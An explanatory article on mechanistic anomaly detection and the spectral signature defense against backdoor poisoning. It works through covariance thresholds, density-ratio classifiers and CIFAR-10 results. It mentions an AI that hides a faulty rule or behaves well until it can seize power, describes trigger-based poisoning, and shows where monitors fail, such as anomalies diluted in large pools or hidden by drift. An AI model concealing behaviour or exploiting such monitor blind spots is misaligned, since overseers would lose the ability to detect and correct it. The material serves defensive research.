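# Detecting anomalous model behavior from a pool of outputs or one output at a time

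## Scoring one output or a whole pool

Anomaly detection finds the few items in a collection that came about differently from the rest. Banks use it on card payments, and factories use it on finished parts. Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have applied it to the internals of neural networks to find outputs that a model produced in an unusual way.

Suppose a language model answers ten thousand questions, working out most of the answers properly but silently applying a faulty rule to some. Because the rule often gives the right answer anyway, marking the answers does not expose it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to behave this way in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. In per-example detection, called online detection in much of the literature, an overseer judges each answer as it arrives, comparing it only with answers already accepted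 as sound. In batch detection, or offline detection, the overseer waits for all ten thousand answers and studies them together before judging any. The benefit of waiting depends largely on whether the faulty answers have something in common.

The accepted stock is the trusted set, the examples on which the overseer assumes the model behaves normally. The ten thousand new answers are the untrusted pool, which contains n unlabeled examples. An unknown fraction ε of them, the anomaly share, is anomalous, so the anomaly count is a = εn. If the faulty rule produced 1% of the answers, a is 100. Detectors usually use the model's representation of an input rather than the text of the answer. The representation is the vector of d numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, and d is often several thousand.

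### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

This use of anomaly detection was proposed by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will see. Ordinarily the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the model predicts the same picture, but the explanation that covered every earlier case (light bouncing off one stable object) no longer applies. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag this prediction as having an abnormal reason, even if nobody had thought of fakes beforehand.

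An input is an outlier here if the model handles it with an unusual mechanism, meaning the internal computation that produces a behavior. A bland question that triggers the faulty rule is therefore an anomaly, while a bizarre question that the model answers in its ordinary way is not. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, compares the task with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into terms that people can understand. Anomaly detection only has to detect that the mechanism differs from the usual one, even if nobody understands how it works.

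Jenner concedes that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition and that researchers go by intuitive judgment. Practical detectors instead work from a hypothesis, which Johnston and colleagues state as the expectation that anomalous examples will be statistical outliers in the network's internal behavior. A detector that relies on representations would miss a faulty rule that left them looking normal, however large the pool. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures similarity with influence functions instead, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same parameters of the network. Its detector also compares each new input with the trusted set.

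The overseer also has no labels. Jenner notes that with examples marked "normal" and "anomalous", the problem would become ordinary supervised learning. But people cannot reliably label successful tampering because it looks like real success, and an AI that behaves well until it can seize power provides no examples beforehand. Filan (2023), introducing an interview on the subject, describes the hope of detecting bad behavior "without having to know exactly what it looks like". Sometimes the overseer does have a little evidence, such as a few failed attempts at tampering, and Jenner would use it.

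Requiring an untrusted pool is less demanding than requiring labels, but the pool may also be unavailable. Jenner notes that such tasks differ, among other things, in whether the pool is available and in how far normal untrusted inputs have drifted from trusted ones. This drift causes problems discussed below.

### Distance from normal

Suppose a representation had only two numbers. The mean of the trusted set is its average point; put it at (0, 0). The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and how far the two vary together. Let it be

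Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

so that each number has variance 5 and the two tend to rise and fall together. The trusted points then form a cigar-shaped cloud along the diagonal. The eigenvectors of Σ are the cloud's own axes, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. Here the top eigenvector, the direction of greatest variation, points along (1, 1) with variance 9. The other points along (1, −1) with variance 1. The standard deviations are 3 and 1.

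Whitening rescales the data so that normal examples vary equally in every direction. In this case it shrinks the long axis by a factor of three, and the cigar becomes a round disc. The Mahalanobis distance of a point x is its distance from the trusted mean μ after whitening:

distance(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The points (3, 3) and (3, −3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 4.24 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.41 and 4.24. Normal examples often fall that far from the mean along the diagonal but rarely that far across it, so only (3, −3) is suspicious. A complete per-example detector fits the mean and covariance to the trusted set, then scores each new example by its Mahalanobis distance.

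Now suppose the anomalies cluster around (1.41, −1.41). Their shift Δ, the distance between their mean and the normal mean in standard deviations, is 2. If normal data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 13.5% of normal examples lie farther out than that point, so an anomaly there does not stand out on its own. But if a pool of a thousand examples contains a hundred of these anomalies, with the same spread as normal data, the whitened pool's variance along (1, −1) rises from 1 to about 1.36. Chance would change it by only 0.04 or 0.05. The pool's top eigenvector now points roughly along the shift, and the detector can score every example by its position on that line. The gain is slight in two dimensions but large in thousands, because the Mahalanobis distance adds up noise from every irrelevant direction.

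Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so it can make a detector look better than it is when they are rare. If 10% of outputs are anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal examples will produce 90 catches and 45 false alarms in a thousand outputs. If only 0.1% are anomalous, it will produce 9 catches and about 500 false alarms in ten thousand outputs, with the same AUROC.

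### The pool as a mixture

The standard notation for such a pool is

F = (1 − ε)D + εW

where D is the distribution of normal examples, W that of anomalous ones, and F that of the pool. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use it for training data into which an attacker has slipped examples that teach a classifier to obey a hidden trigger. They have no trusted set, so their detector must take the larger population to be the normal one, and they require ε to be below one half. A trusted set removes that need. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, study the same mixture with a trusted sample at hand and do not assume that anomalies are rare.

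A mode is a group of anomalies that move the representation in the same way. If W has one mode, it is a single cloud at distance Δ from D in a single direction. If it has K modes, it is itself a mixture,

W = w₁W₁ + … + w_K W_K

with weights that add up to 1 and a separate direction for each cloud. With equal weights every mode gets a/K examples. So the hundred faulty answers from before all push the same way when K is 1. When K is 20 only five push any one way, and when K is 100 each stands alone. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, give this as their intuition for when a pool should help: a few modes with many examples each make the batch problem easier, and more modes than anomalies may not.

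Modes are not quite the same as mechanisms or triggers. In Johnston and colleagues' setup, any of sixteen names in the prompt triggers the same faulty rule, so one mechanism can have many triggers. Whether one mechanism also has a single effect on the representation must be tested. EleutherAI claims only that a single faulty strategy "plausibly" corresponds to a single mode. That caution seems right, because a rule might well affect the representation differently on arithmetic than on geography.

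### Whether, which, and what comes next

"Detecting anomalies in a pool" can mean determining whether the pool contains any, identifying which examples are anomalous, or catching the next anomaly when it arrives. These tasks differ more than one might expect.

The easiest question to settle about a pool is whether it contains any anomalies at all. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, simulated a million scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then replaced a thousand of them with scores whose mean was about 2.04. Flagging every score above 2.04 would catch about 500 of the anomalies along with about 21,000 normal scores. Their test instead counts the scores above each of a range of cutoffs, compares each count with the number expected by chance, and takes the most statistically significant excess. When the anomalies' mean is this low,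 the best cutoff is about twice that mean. About 24 of a million normal scores would be expected above 4.07, compared with about 44 when the anomalies are present, an excess of more than four standard deviations. Their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), reports a nearly identical simulation, repeated a hundred times, in which the test's values with and without anomalies were well separated.

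Yet roughly half of those 44 scores are normal, and nearly 980 of the thousand anomalies lie below the cutoff. We can show that the pool contains anomalies, but we can't identify most of them. Donoho and Jin describe a range of values for the share of shifted scores and the size of the shift in which one can establish that shifted scores exist but cannot estimate which they are. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, data can show that a pool contains anomalies but can never show that it contains none, because anomalies may resemble normal examples arbitrarily closely.

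Saying which examples are anomalous is identification, and here Blanchard and colleagues have a neat argument for the pool. Write p_F, p_D and p_W for the densities of the three distributions, that is, how thickly each one covers a given point. Dividing the mixture by p_D gives

p_F(x) / p_D(x) = (1 − ε) + ε · p_W(x) / p_D(x)

The ratio on the right is the ideal anomaly score, but computing it requires labeled anomalies. The ratio on the left requires only the pool and the trusted set. The two ratios rise together, so they rank examples identically, and the overseer does not need to know ε. With unlimited data, a classifier trained to distinguish the pool from the trusted set would therefore separate anomalies from normal examples as well as one trained on labels. A detector without a pool has to rely on an assumption about p_W. The usual method flags examples that fall where trusted examples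 are sparse, which is optimal only if anomalies are spread evenly over the region that normal examples occupy. This method misses anomalies that fall where normal examples are common. If many anomalies cluster there, a detector with a pool can still find them, because the pool is denser there than the trusted set.

That argument depends heavily on having unlimited data. In the bound that Blanchard and colleagues prove, errors in telling the pool from the trusted set can grow by a factor of 1/ε when the classifier is used to detect anomalies, where ε is the anomalous share of the pool. If that share is 1%, the errors can grow a hundredfold. The argument also requires the normal part of the pool to follow the same distribution as the trusted set. If the trusted questions were easy and the new ones are hard, the classifier will learn to detect hard questions.

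To catch future anomalies, an overseer can fit a detector to yesterday's pool and run it on today's outputs one at a time. The detector should do well on modes that were in the pool, but the pool doesn't help it catch the first example of a new mode.

### When there is time to wait

How much that first example matters depends on how much harm it can do. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Developers can then collect data on what went wrong and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. In the formal version, the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between retrainings, must be small compared with everything at stake. Batch detection suits low-stakes situations. Johnston and colleagues make the same link, likening the offline setting to gradually reducing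 a fault as examples of it accumulate, and the online setting to catching a fault the first time it appears in deployment.

If an AI might attempt a takeover, or an attacker needs to use a backdoor only once, detecting the pattern after fifty pooled examples is too late. Even an immediate alarm might not be enough. ARC points out that shutting a system down temporarily could cause a catastrophe in some settings, and that people may be unable to supervise the flagged cases properly.

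High-stakes outputs do not always have to be scored one at a time, though. A company that can hold back a day's outputs can examine them as a pool before any of them takes effect. Low stakes per decision also do not make a situation safe. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that no single act could do much damage, but where things still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. If those pieces share a mechanism, a pool is a good place to look for them.

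## A worked model: one shared shift in Gaussian data

Suppose each of a model's representations is a vector of d = 1,000 numbers, whitened so that normal examples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. A faulty mechanism produces some of the outputs. These anomalies form a single mode with the same spread as normal examples, but their mean lies Δ = 6 standard deviations away, in a direction u that the overseer doesn't know. The pool holds n = 5,000 examples, and a share ε = 5% of them, or a = 250, are anomalies.

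We also assume that the overseer knows the normal mean and covariance exactly. In practice, this requires a trusted set much larger than d. Whitening requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible if the matrix is estimated from fewer than 1,000 examples.

A shift of six standard deviations is obvious when the representation is a single number, but a detector that scores examples one at a time mostly misses it when the representation has a thousand numbers.

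### Scoring each example by its distance

After whitening, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal example is the sum of 1,000 squared numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 1,000, variance 2,000, and a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds Δ² = 36 on average to an anomaly's sum, giving it a mean of 1,036 and a standard deviation of about 46. A typical anomaly therefore lies less than one standard deviation farther out than a typical normal example.

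The AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly has a larger squared distance than a random normal example. The anomaly's squared distance minus the normal example's is roughly Gaussian, with mean 36 and standard deviation √(2,000 + 2,144) ≈ 64, so it is positive with probability Φ(36/64) ≈ 0.71, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. With a cutoff of about 1,075, which flags 5% of normal examples, the detector catches about 50 of the 250 anomalies and raises nearly 240 false alarms.

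Now suppose the overseer knows u. The detector can ignore the other 999 directions and score each example by its position along u, t = uᵀx. Normal examples have t around 0 and anomalies have t around 6, both with standard deviation 1. The AUROC is Φ(6/√2), which exceeds 0.9999. A cutoff at t = 3 would flag about six normal examples and usually catch every anomaly.

So nearly all the difficulty comes from not knowing the direction of the shift. A single anomaly doesn't reveal it, because the noise has a typical length of √1,000 ≈ 32, much larger than the displacement of 6.

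### Finding the direction in the pool

Take any direction v of unit length and average the squared positions (vᵀx)² over the pool. Normal examples contribute 1 on average, whatever the direction. Anomalies also contribute 1 in directions perpendicular to u, but along u they contribute 1 + 36. The expected average along u is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 37 = 2.8, against 1 in every perpendicular direction. In matrix form, the pool's second moment about the trusted mean is, in expectation,

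E[xxᵀ] = I + εΔ² uuᵀ

The excess variance along u, εΔ² = 1.8, will be called β. (Measured from the pool's own mean, as in the two-dimensional example, it would be ε(1 − ε)Δ² = 1.71.)

A University of Washington lecture, *Fast algorithms for robust mean estimation via MMW* (2025), gives a more extreme case of the same effect. It places every bad point at a distance of 10/√ε along one axis, which raises the variance along that axis by 100 however small ε is. But the displacement does not grow with the dimension d, so when d is large enough, the bad points have ordinary lengths and a detector based only on length misses them.

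If the overseer had u as a candidate in advance, an excess of 1.8 would be overwhelming evidence, since chance moves the average along any one direction by only √(2/5,000) = 0.02. But the detector has to search every direction, and in a thousand dimensions some look stretched by luck. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the range for pure noise, where the eigenvalues of the sample matrix fill the interval from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² as d and n grow in a fixed ratio. With d/n = 0.2, that interval runs from 0.31 to 2.09. Even a pool with no anomalies would therefore have a top eigenvector with an apparent variance of about 2.09, in a random direction.

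### How strong the signal must be

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out when real structure breaks out of this noise. They studied the spiked covariance model, in which Gaussian data have variance 1 in all but a few directions. The largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if the true variance along some direction exceeds 1 + √(d/n). For the pool, the condition is

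εΔ² > √(d/n)

Below that value, in the limit of large d and n, the top eigenvector becomes perpendicular to u and carries no information about it.

Their proof is for complex-valued data, and they conjectured the same critical value for real data. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves a result for real Gaussian noise plus any fixed low-rank pattern, which fits this example exactly. Here the pattern is one vector, 6u, added to 250 of the 5,000 examples, so its rank is one.

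Baik and colleagues wrote that they had no intuitive reason for the critical value. A short argument in *Mathematics of Data Science* goes some way toward supplying one. Call the noise eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. If the signal creates a separate eigenvalue λ above them, then for large d that eigenvalue must satisfy

average of λᵢ / (λ − λᵢ) = 1/β

The left side grows as λ falls toward the noise. A weaker signal makes the right side larger, so the solution λ is closer to the noise. The left side reaches its maximum, 1/√(d/n), at the upper edge of the noise. If β is smaller than √(d/n), the equation has no solution outside the noise and no eigenvalue stands out. The same book shows the effect in simulated data with 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, where the threshold is 0.71. With an excess of 1.5, one eigenvalue is clearly separate from the others. With 0.5, the histogram of eigenvalues looks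 the same as for pure noise.

For the pool of 5,000, the threshold is √0.2 ≈ 0.45, and the excess of 1.8 is far above it. The top eigenvalue is about 3.11, well above the noise edge of 2.09. If the anomaly share stays at 5%, the smallest pool for which the excess exceeds the threshold has 1,000/1.8² ≈ 310 examples, of which only 15 or 16 are anomalous.

Passing the threshold doesn't make the estimated direction accurate. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the limiting squared cosine of the angle between the top eigenvector and the true direction. In the notation used here,

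cos² = (1 − (d/n)/β²) / (1 + (d/n)/β)

With d/n = 0.2 and β = 1.8 this is 0.938/1.111 = 0.844, a cosine of about 0.92. Projected onto the estimated direction, the anomalies lie 6 × 0.92 ≈ 5.5 standard deviations from the normal mean, and the AUROC is about 0.99995. The pool has recovered almost everything that knowing u would give. (An eigenvector has no sign, but the pool's mean lies on the anomalies' side, which settles it.)

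The detector scores the same examples from which it computed the eigenvector, and each example's noise has pulled that eigenvector slightly toward itself. A companion formula in Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi lets us calculate the effect. The spread of the scores grows from 1 to about 1.11, and the gap between anomalies and normal examples grows from 5.5 to about 6.1. Both grow in the same proportion, so the ranking is as good as it would be on fresh examples.

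The formula predicts that detection still works well in smaller pools. For 1,000 examples with 50 anomalies, it predicts a cosine of 0.67 and an AUROC of 0.998. For 500 examples with 25 anomalies, it predicts 0.43 and 0.96. These are limiting values. At any fixed size, the threshold isn't sharp, and the probability of losing the direction rises gradually, according to *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009). Detection is unlikely to work well with 320 examples.

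### How a larger pool buries the anomalies

So far the share of anomalies has stayed fixed, and then more data always helps. Suppose instead that the number of anomalies is fixed at 250 and the overseer keeps adding normal examples. The excess is β = aΔ²/n, which falls in proportion to 1/n. The threshold √(d/n) falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so at some point it overtakes the signal. Rearranging the condition gives

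a > √(nd) / Δ²

With a = 250, d = 1,000 and Δ = 6, this fails when n exceeds 81,000. Until then, the squared cosine falls linearly with n, as 0.9 − n/90,000.

| Pool size | Anomaly share | Cosine with u | AUROC, top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 0.92 | 0.99995 |
| 20,000 | 1.25% | 0.82 | 0.9998 |
| 40,000 | 0.63% | 0.67 | 0.998 |
| 60,000 | 0.42% | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 75,000 | 0.33% | 0.26 | 0.86 |
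| 81,000 | 0.31% | 0 | 0.5 |

The AUROC column makes detection in the middle rows look better than it is, because anomalies are rare there. At 60,000 examples, a cutoff that catches about 225 of the anomalies also flags about 3,000 normal examples. Per-example detection with the plain Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.71 at every pool size, so it is the better detector from roughly 79,000 examples onward.

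How the overseer should divide the data therefore depends on when the anomalies arrive. If all 250 occur among one day's 5,000 outputs, that day's pool exposes them almost perfectly. Merge it with sixteen clean days of the same size and they vanish. If they occur evenly over time, though, splitting the data only makes things worse, and the overseer needs a very large pool. At a fixed share the condition becomes n > d/(ε²Δ⁴). A share of 1% requires about 7,700 examples, and a share of 0.1% requires about 770,000. Anomalies that are ten times rarer need a pool a hundred times larger. (Dividing the anomalies among K equal modes would similarly leave each direction with only a K-th of the excess.)

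Part of this limit comes from the method. *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering* (Dong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that a covariance matrix is an average over all pairs of examples. A pair of normal examples contributes only noise, and in the pool of 81,000, only about 0.6% of pairs join an anomaly to a normal example. The paper's method keeps only pairs that lie far apart, in the hope of discarding mostly uninformative ones. In simulations with 4,096 examples in 128 dimensions, it began to work at smaller separations than ordinary principal component analysis, which relies on top eigenvectors. The advantage grew as the smaller group shrank toward 32 examples.

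Their remedy would do little for the worked example, however. It can tell same-kind pairs from mixed pairs only if Δ is well above d^(1/4), which is 5.6 here. Half the squared distance between two examples averages 1,000 for a same-kind pair and 1,018 for a mixed pair, each with a standard deviation of about 45. With its cutoff at 1,009, the method would misjudge about two pairs in five. There may also be limits that no practical method can beat. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) shows that when there are many clusters, identifying them below the spectral threshold is possible in principle, but conjectures that it is computationally hard.

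### Training a classifier to tell the pool from the trusted set

Real representations aren't Gaussian. Tran and colleagues' separation lemma needs only a bound on the variance, at the price of a stronger shift, but it still concerns means and directions. The density-ratio argument of Blanchard and colleagues needs neither. In the Gaussian example, its ideal score, (1 − ε) + ε · p_W(x)/p_D(x), becomes

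0.95 + 0.05 · exp(6t − 18)

where t is again the position along u. The score is 0.95 at t = 0, exactly 1 at t = 3, and about 3.3 million at t = 6. It depends on nothing except t, so a classifier that learned it would have found u without anyone assuming a shared direction.

Blanchard and colleagues state their theorem in terms of errors, which also makes it easy to check a detector. Fix the share α of normal examples that a detector may flag. The share of the pool that it flags is then

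(1 − ε)α + ε × (share of anomalies caught)

The first term is the same for every detector with that α, so the detector that flags the largest share of the pool also catches the most anomalies. The overseer can measure that share without labels. In the worked example, with α = 5%, the Mahalanobis distance flags about 5.8% of the pool and the position along u flags about 9.75%.

Those percentages also give a lower bound on the anomaly share ε. If a detector flags a share q of the pool, then ε is at least (q − α)/(1 − α). Ignoring sampling error, this bound is 0.8% for the Mahalanobis distance and 5%, the true share, for the position along u.

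All this assumes a trusted set without anomalies, but the ranking survives if some have slipped in. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, prove this for particle physics, where researchers want to separate two kinds of particle spray and have only mixtures of them. Let a share f₁ of the pool be anomalous and a smaller share f₂ of the trusted set, and write L for p_W/p_D. The ideal score is

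(f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)

The score still rises with L whenever f₁ is greater than f₂, but with less contrast. If 5% of the pool and 1% of the trusted set are anomalous, the score cannot exceed 5, however extreme the example. The cutoff is also harder for the overseer to set, because the share of trusted examples flagged is no longer the false-alarm rate. Metodiev and colleagues suggest setting it with small samples whose proportions of normal and anomalous examples are known.

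None of these theorems gives the amount of data a classifier needs. Blanchard and colleagues bound how far a detector's miss rate can exceed that of the best classifier of the same type. The bound depends on the classifier's flexibility, measured by its VC dimension, which is 1,001 for linear rules in 1,000 dimensions. With 5,000 trusted and 5,000 pooled examples, the bound for these rules is 52 times an unspecified constant. A miss rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here. Even if the constant were 1, lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 3.5 billion examples of each kind.

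That guarantee covers the worst possible distributions, and the Gaussian case is much easier. A simple linear classifier can use the difference between the two sample means as its direction. The anomalies move the pool's mean by εΔ = 0.3 along u, while sampling noise moves the difference by about 0.63 in random directions. The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.43 with u and an AUROC of about 0.97, well above 0.71, though the top eigenvector does better from the same pool.

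Comparing means has no threshold beyond which it stops working, so "vanish" above is too strong for this method. At 81,000 examples, where the top eigenvector fails completely, the difference between the pool's mean and an exactly known normal mean would still give an AUROC of about 0.76. But the 250 anomalies move the pool's mean by less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation, so a change of that size in ordinary inputs since the overseer collected the trusted set would hide them.

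A pool with no anomalies causes a different problem. The classifier has to separate two identical distributions, and in experiments by Blanchard and colleagues its AUROC fell to nearly 0.5. The detector would then be useless against a later anomaly that even simple distance scoring might catch. Their solution is to add a few artificial points to the pool, spread uniformly over the data's range. If the pool has no real anomalies, the classifier learns to separate normal examples from uniform ones, so it flags whatever falls where normal data are sparse. Any real anomalies in the pool outnumber the artificial points and dominate the training.

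### Learning from positive and unlabeled data

Machine learning researchers call this problem positive-unlabeled learning. The learner has labeled examples of one class, called positive, and many unlabeled examples of both classes. Here the trusted set is the labeled class, so "positive" refers to the normal examples.

One influential method, by Elkan and Noto, trains two classifiers. As *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes it, the first learns to tell labeled from unlabeled examples. The second trains on every unlabeled example twice, once as a positive and once as a negative, with weights that reflect the first classifier's confidence. The method relies on the labeled examples being a random subset of all positives. For an overseer, the trusted set must therefore be a random sample of the model's current normal outputs.

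Elkan and Noto's sampling scheme lets them estimate the proportion of each class, but Blanchard and colleagues object that the scheme doesn't hold in many applications. Other methods in this literature assume that the proportion is known. Fixing the false-alarm rate removes the need to know it, since the best detector at a given α is the same for every ε. A third group of methods picks out the unlabeled examples that look most unlike the labeled ones, trains on those, and repeats. These methods tend to be sensitive to the initial choice, which is a serious weakness in cases like the worked example, where the first picks would be mostly false alarms.

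### When the pool misleads or adds little

Even without the Gaussian assumption, normal examples in the pool must resemble the trusted set. Suppose users take up a harmless new topic that accounts for 10% of the pool and shifts representations by 6 standard deviations in a direction perpendicular to u. It adds an excess of 3.6, twice that of the anomalies. The top eigenvector then points toward the topic, and the AUROC falls to about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The anomalies still produce a second large eigenvalue, but there is no way to tell from the numbers that the second direction is the bad one. The topic would mislead a classifier in the same way. Per-example scoring would also give examples of the topic high distances, but only as high as those of the anomalies, so its AUROC would fall much less.

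Even without new topics, noise in real data can vary between directions or be non-Gaussian, which makes counting eigenvalues above the noise edge unreliable. *Mathematics of Data Science* describes several remedies, including whitening, and notes that many problems in this area remain open.

In other cases the pool is reliable but unnecessary. If the representation had 10 dimensions instead of 1,000, the Mahalanobis distance alone would give an AUROC of about 0.999 for the same shift of 6. In 1,000 dimensions, it reaches about 0.999 when Δ is 15. That is still well below what Dong and colleagues call a strong separation, which far exceeds the typical length of the noise, here about 32. A shift below about 3 is too weak to show up in the top eigenvector of this pool. The pool helps most when the shift is between these values. When Δ is 4, scoring one example at a time gives an AUROC of 0.60,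 and using the pool of 5,000 raises it to 0.98.

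## One trigger in an image classifier: the spectral signature defense

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a few examples in a model's training data so that the trained model responds to a hidden signal. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a red square. The attacker pastes the square onto a small share of the training images and labels those images "dog". The trained classifier still recognizes a picture of a horse, but it answers "dog" if someone adds the red square. The square is the trigger, and "dog" is the target label.

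Ordinary tests don't expose the attack, because the classifier's accuracy on unmarked images doesn't fall. But whoever trains the classifier has the whole training set and can examine it as a pool. The planted images share one mark and one false label, so they nearly fit the worked model, which has a single shared shift. In 2018, when they knew of no other defense that worked, Tran and colleagues proposed one that looks for that shift. They called the evidence of the shift a spectral signature because it appears in the spectrum, or set of eigenvalues, of the representations' covariance matrix.

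### Scoring all the images with one label

The defense has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the full training set, including any poisoned images.
2. Take all the images with one label and record the network's representation of each, from a late layer.
3. Subtract the average of these representations from each of them.
4. Stack the results into a matrix with one row per image and find its top singular vector v, which is also the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
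5. Score each image by its squared position along v.
6. Discard the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added.
7. Repeat this for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Without a trusted set, the defender has to compute the average from the pool itself. Because each image's position is squared, the defender doesn't need to know which side of the average the poisoned images lie on.

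The defense depends heavily on sorting the training images by label. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. If an attacker adds 250 marked images, they make up 0.5% of the training set but 4.8% of the images with the target label. Sorting also removes the differences between, say, trucks and frogs, which would otherwise account for most of the variance.

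The defense ranks images but does not determine whether any were poisoned, so it discards images even when there has been no attack. If it is set to allow for 250 poisoned images per label, it removes 375 from each label, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean.

### How far apart the two groups must be

Among images with the target label, let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the clean representations (D) and the poisoned ones (W) in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that v separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is large enough:

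‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The means must be √120 ≈ 11σ apart if 5% of the pool is poisoned, and √600 ≈ 24σ apart if 1% is.

"Separates" means that, for some cutoff distance from the pool's mean along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond the cutoff and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it. This standard is fairly loose. With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, up to 238 clean images could lie beyond the cutoff. Discarding 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images allows for some of these.

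The proof starts from the covariance of the pool. Writing δ for the vector from one mean to the other, it is

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ

The last term is the variance from the gap between the two groups' means. At ε = 5% and a distance of 11σ, it contributes 5.7σ² along δ. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is also at least 5.7σ². The first two terms add up to at most σ² in any direction, so at least 4.7σ² of the variance along v comes from the gap. The two means must therefore be at least 9.9σ apart along v.

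The rest follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which says that at most a fraction σ²/t² of any distribution lies more than t from its mean. That fraction is 5% when t is 4.47σ. The pool's mean lies about 0.5σ from the clean mean along v, so a cutoff at 4.97σ from the pool's mean excludes at most 5% of clean examples. The poisoned mean is 9.45σ from the pool's mean, or 4.48σ beyond the cutoff, so at most 5% of poisoned examples lie within the cutoff. The margin is narrow, but Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

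The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which covers every possible distribution. For Gaussian data, only 5% of examples lie more than about two standard deviations from the mean, and in the worked model a shift of 6 was enough for near-perfect detection at the same anomaly share. The lemma also takes σ from the direction with the most variance, even if the poisoned images shift along a direction with less. A version for finite samples is stricter, requiring a distance of about 14σ at 5% and a pool whose size grows roughly in proportion to d/ε.

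### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tried 18 combinations of labels and marks. Each mark was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape. They ran each attack with 250 poisoned images and again with 500. With 250, the networks gave the target label to between 74% and 99.8% of marked test images, about 94% on average. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed between 92% and 93%, the same as for a network trained on clean data.

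The defense then removed all 250 poisoned images in 9 of the 18 cases, and all 500 in 11 of them. These four runs with 250 images cover the range of results:

| Target label | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Same images, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
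| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The defense missed the most poisoned images in the weakest attack and none in the six attacks that succeeded more than 98% of the time. This fits the explanation Tran and colleagues give for the method. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, and the mark predicts it perfectly, so a network that has learned the backdoor well also represents marked images very differently from unmarked ones. The first row also shows that a defender doesn't have to find every poisoned image, since the 57 that remained were too few to restore the backdoor.

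The shift is visible in the singular values of the representations, which measure the spread along each main direction. For clean bird images, the three largest were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After the attacker added marked airplanes labeled "bird", they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The two largest clean values reappeared almost unchanged in second and third place, so the airplanes added a new main direction rather than increasing the spread along an existing one. With marked cars labeled "cat", the top value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, and the former top value reappeared in second place.

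These figures also show that the real attacks did not meet the lemma's condition. The airplanes moved the mean of the "bird" representations by 6.2. If there were 500 of them among 5,500 images, their own mean must lie eleven times as far from the clean mean, or about 68 away. The largest standard deviation among clean birds is 1,194/√5,000 ≈ 17, so the distance is about 4σ. For the cars it is about 5.6σ. The lemma requires 8.1σ at this share of poison, yet the pooled direction clearly separated poisoned from clean images. This is probably largely because the images otherwise vary less along the new top direction than along the clean one. If the new direction points straight along the shift, the remaining spread along it is only about 10, and the poisoned images lie seven or eight of those smaller standard deviations away.

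Scores that don't use the pool did much worse on the same kind of data. The length of an image's representation vector separated the groups a little but left a large overlap, and position along a random direction wasn't enough to separate them either. This agrees with the worked model, where a shift that was obvious along one line almost disappeared in the total distance. But vector length is a crude per-example score, with no whitening and no clean reference set, so we can't infer from this comparison how a better per-example score would have done.

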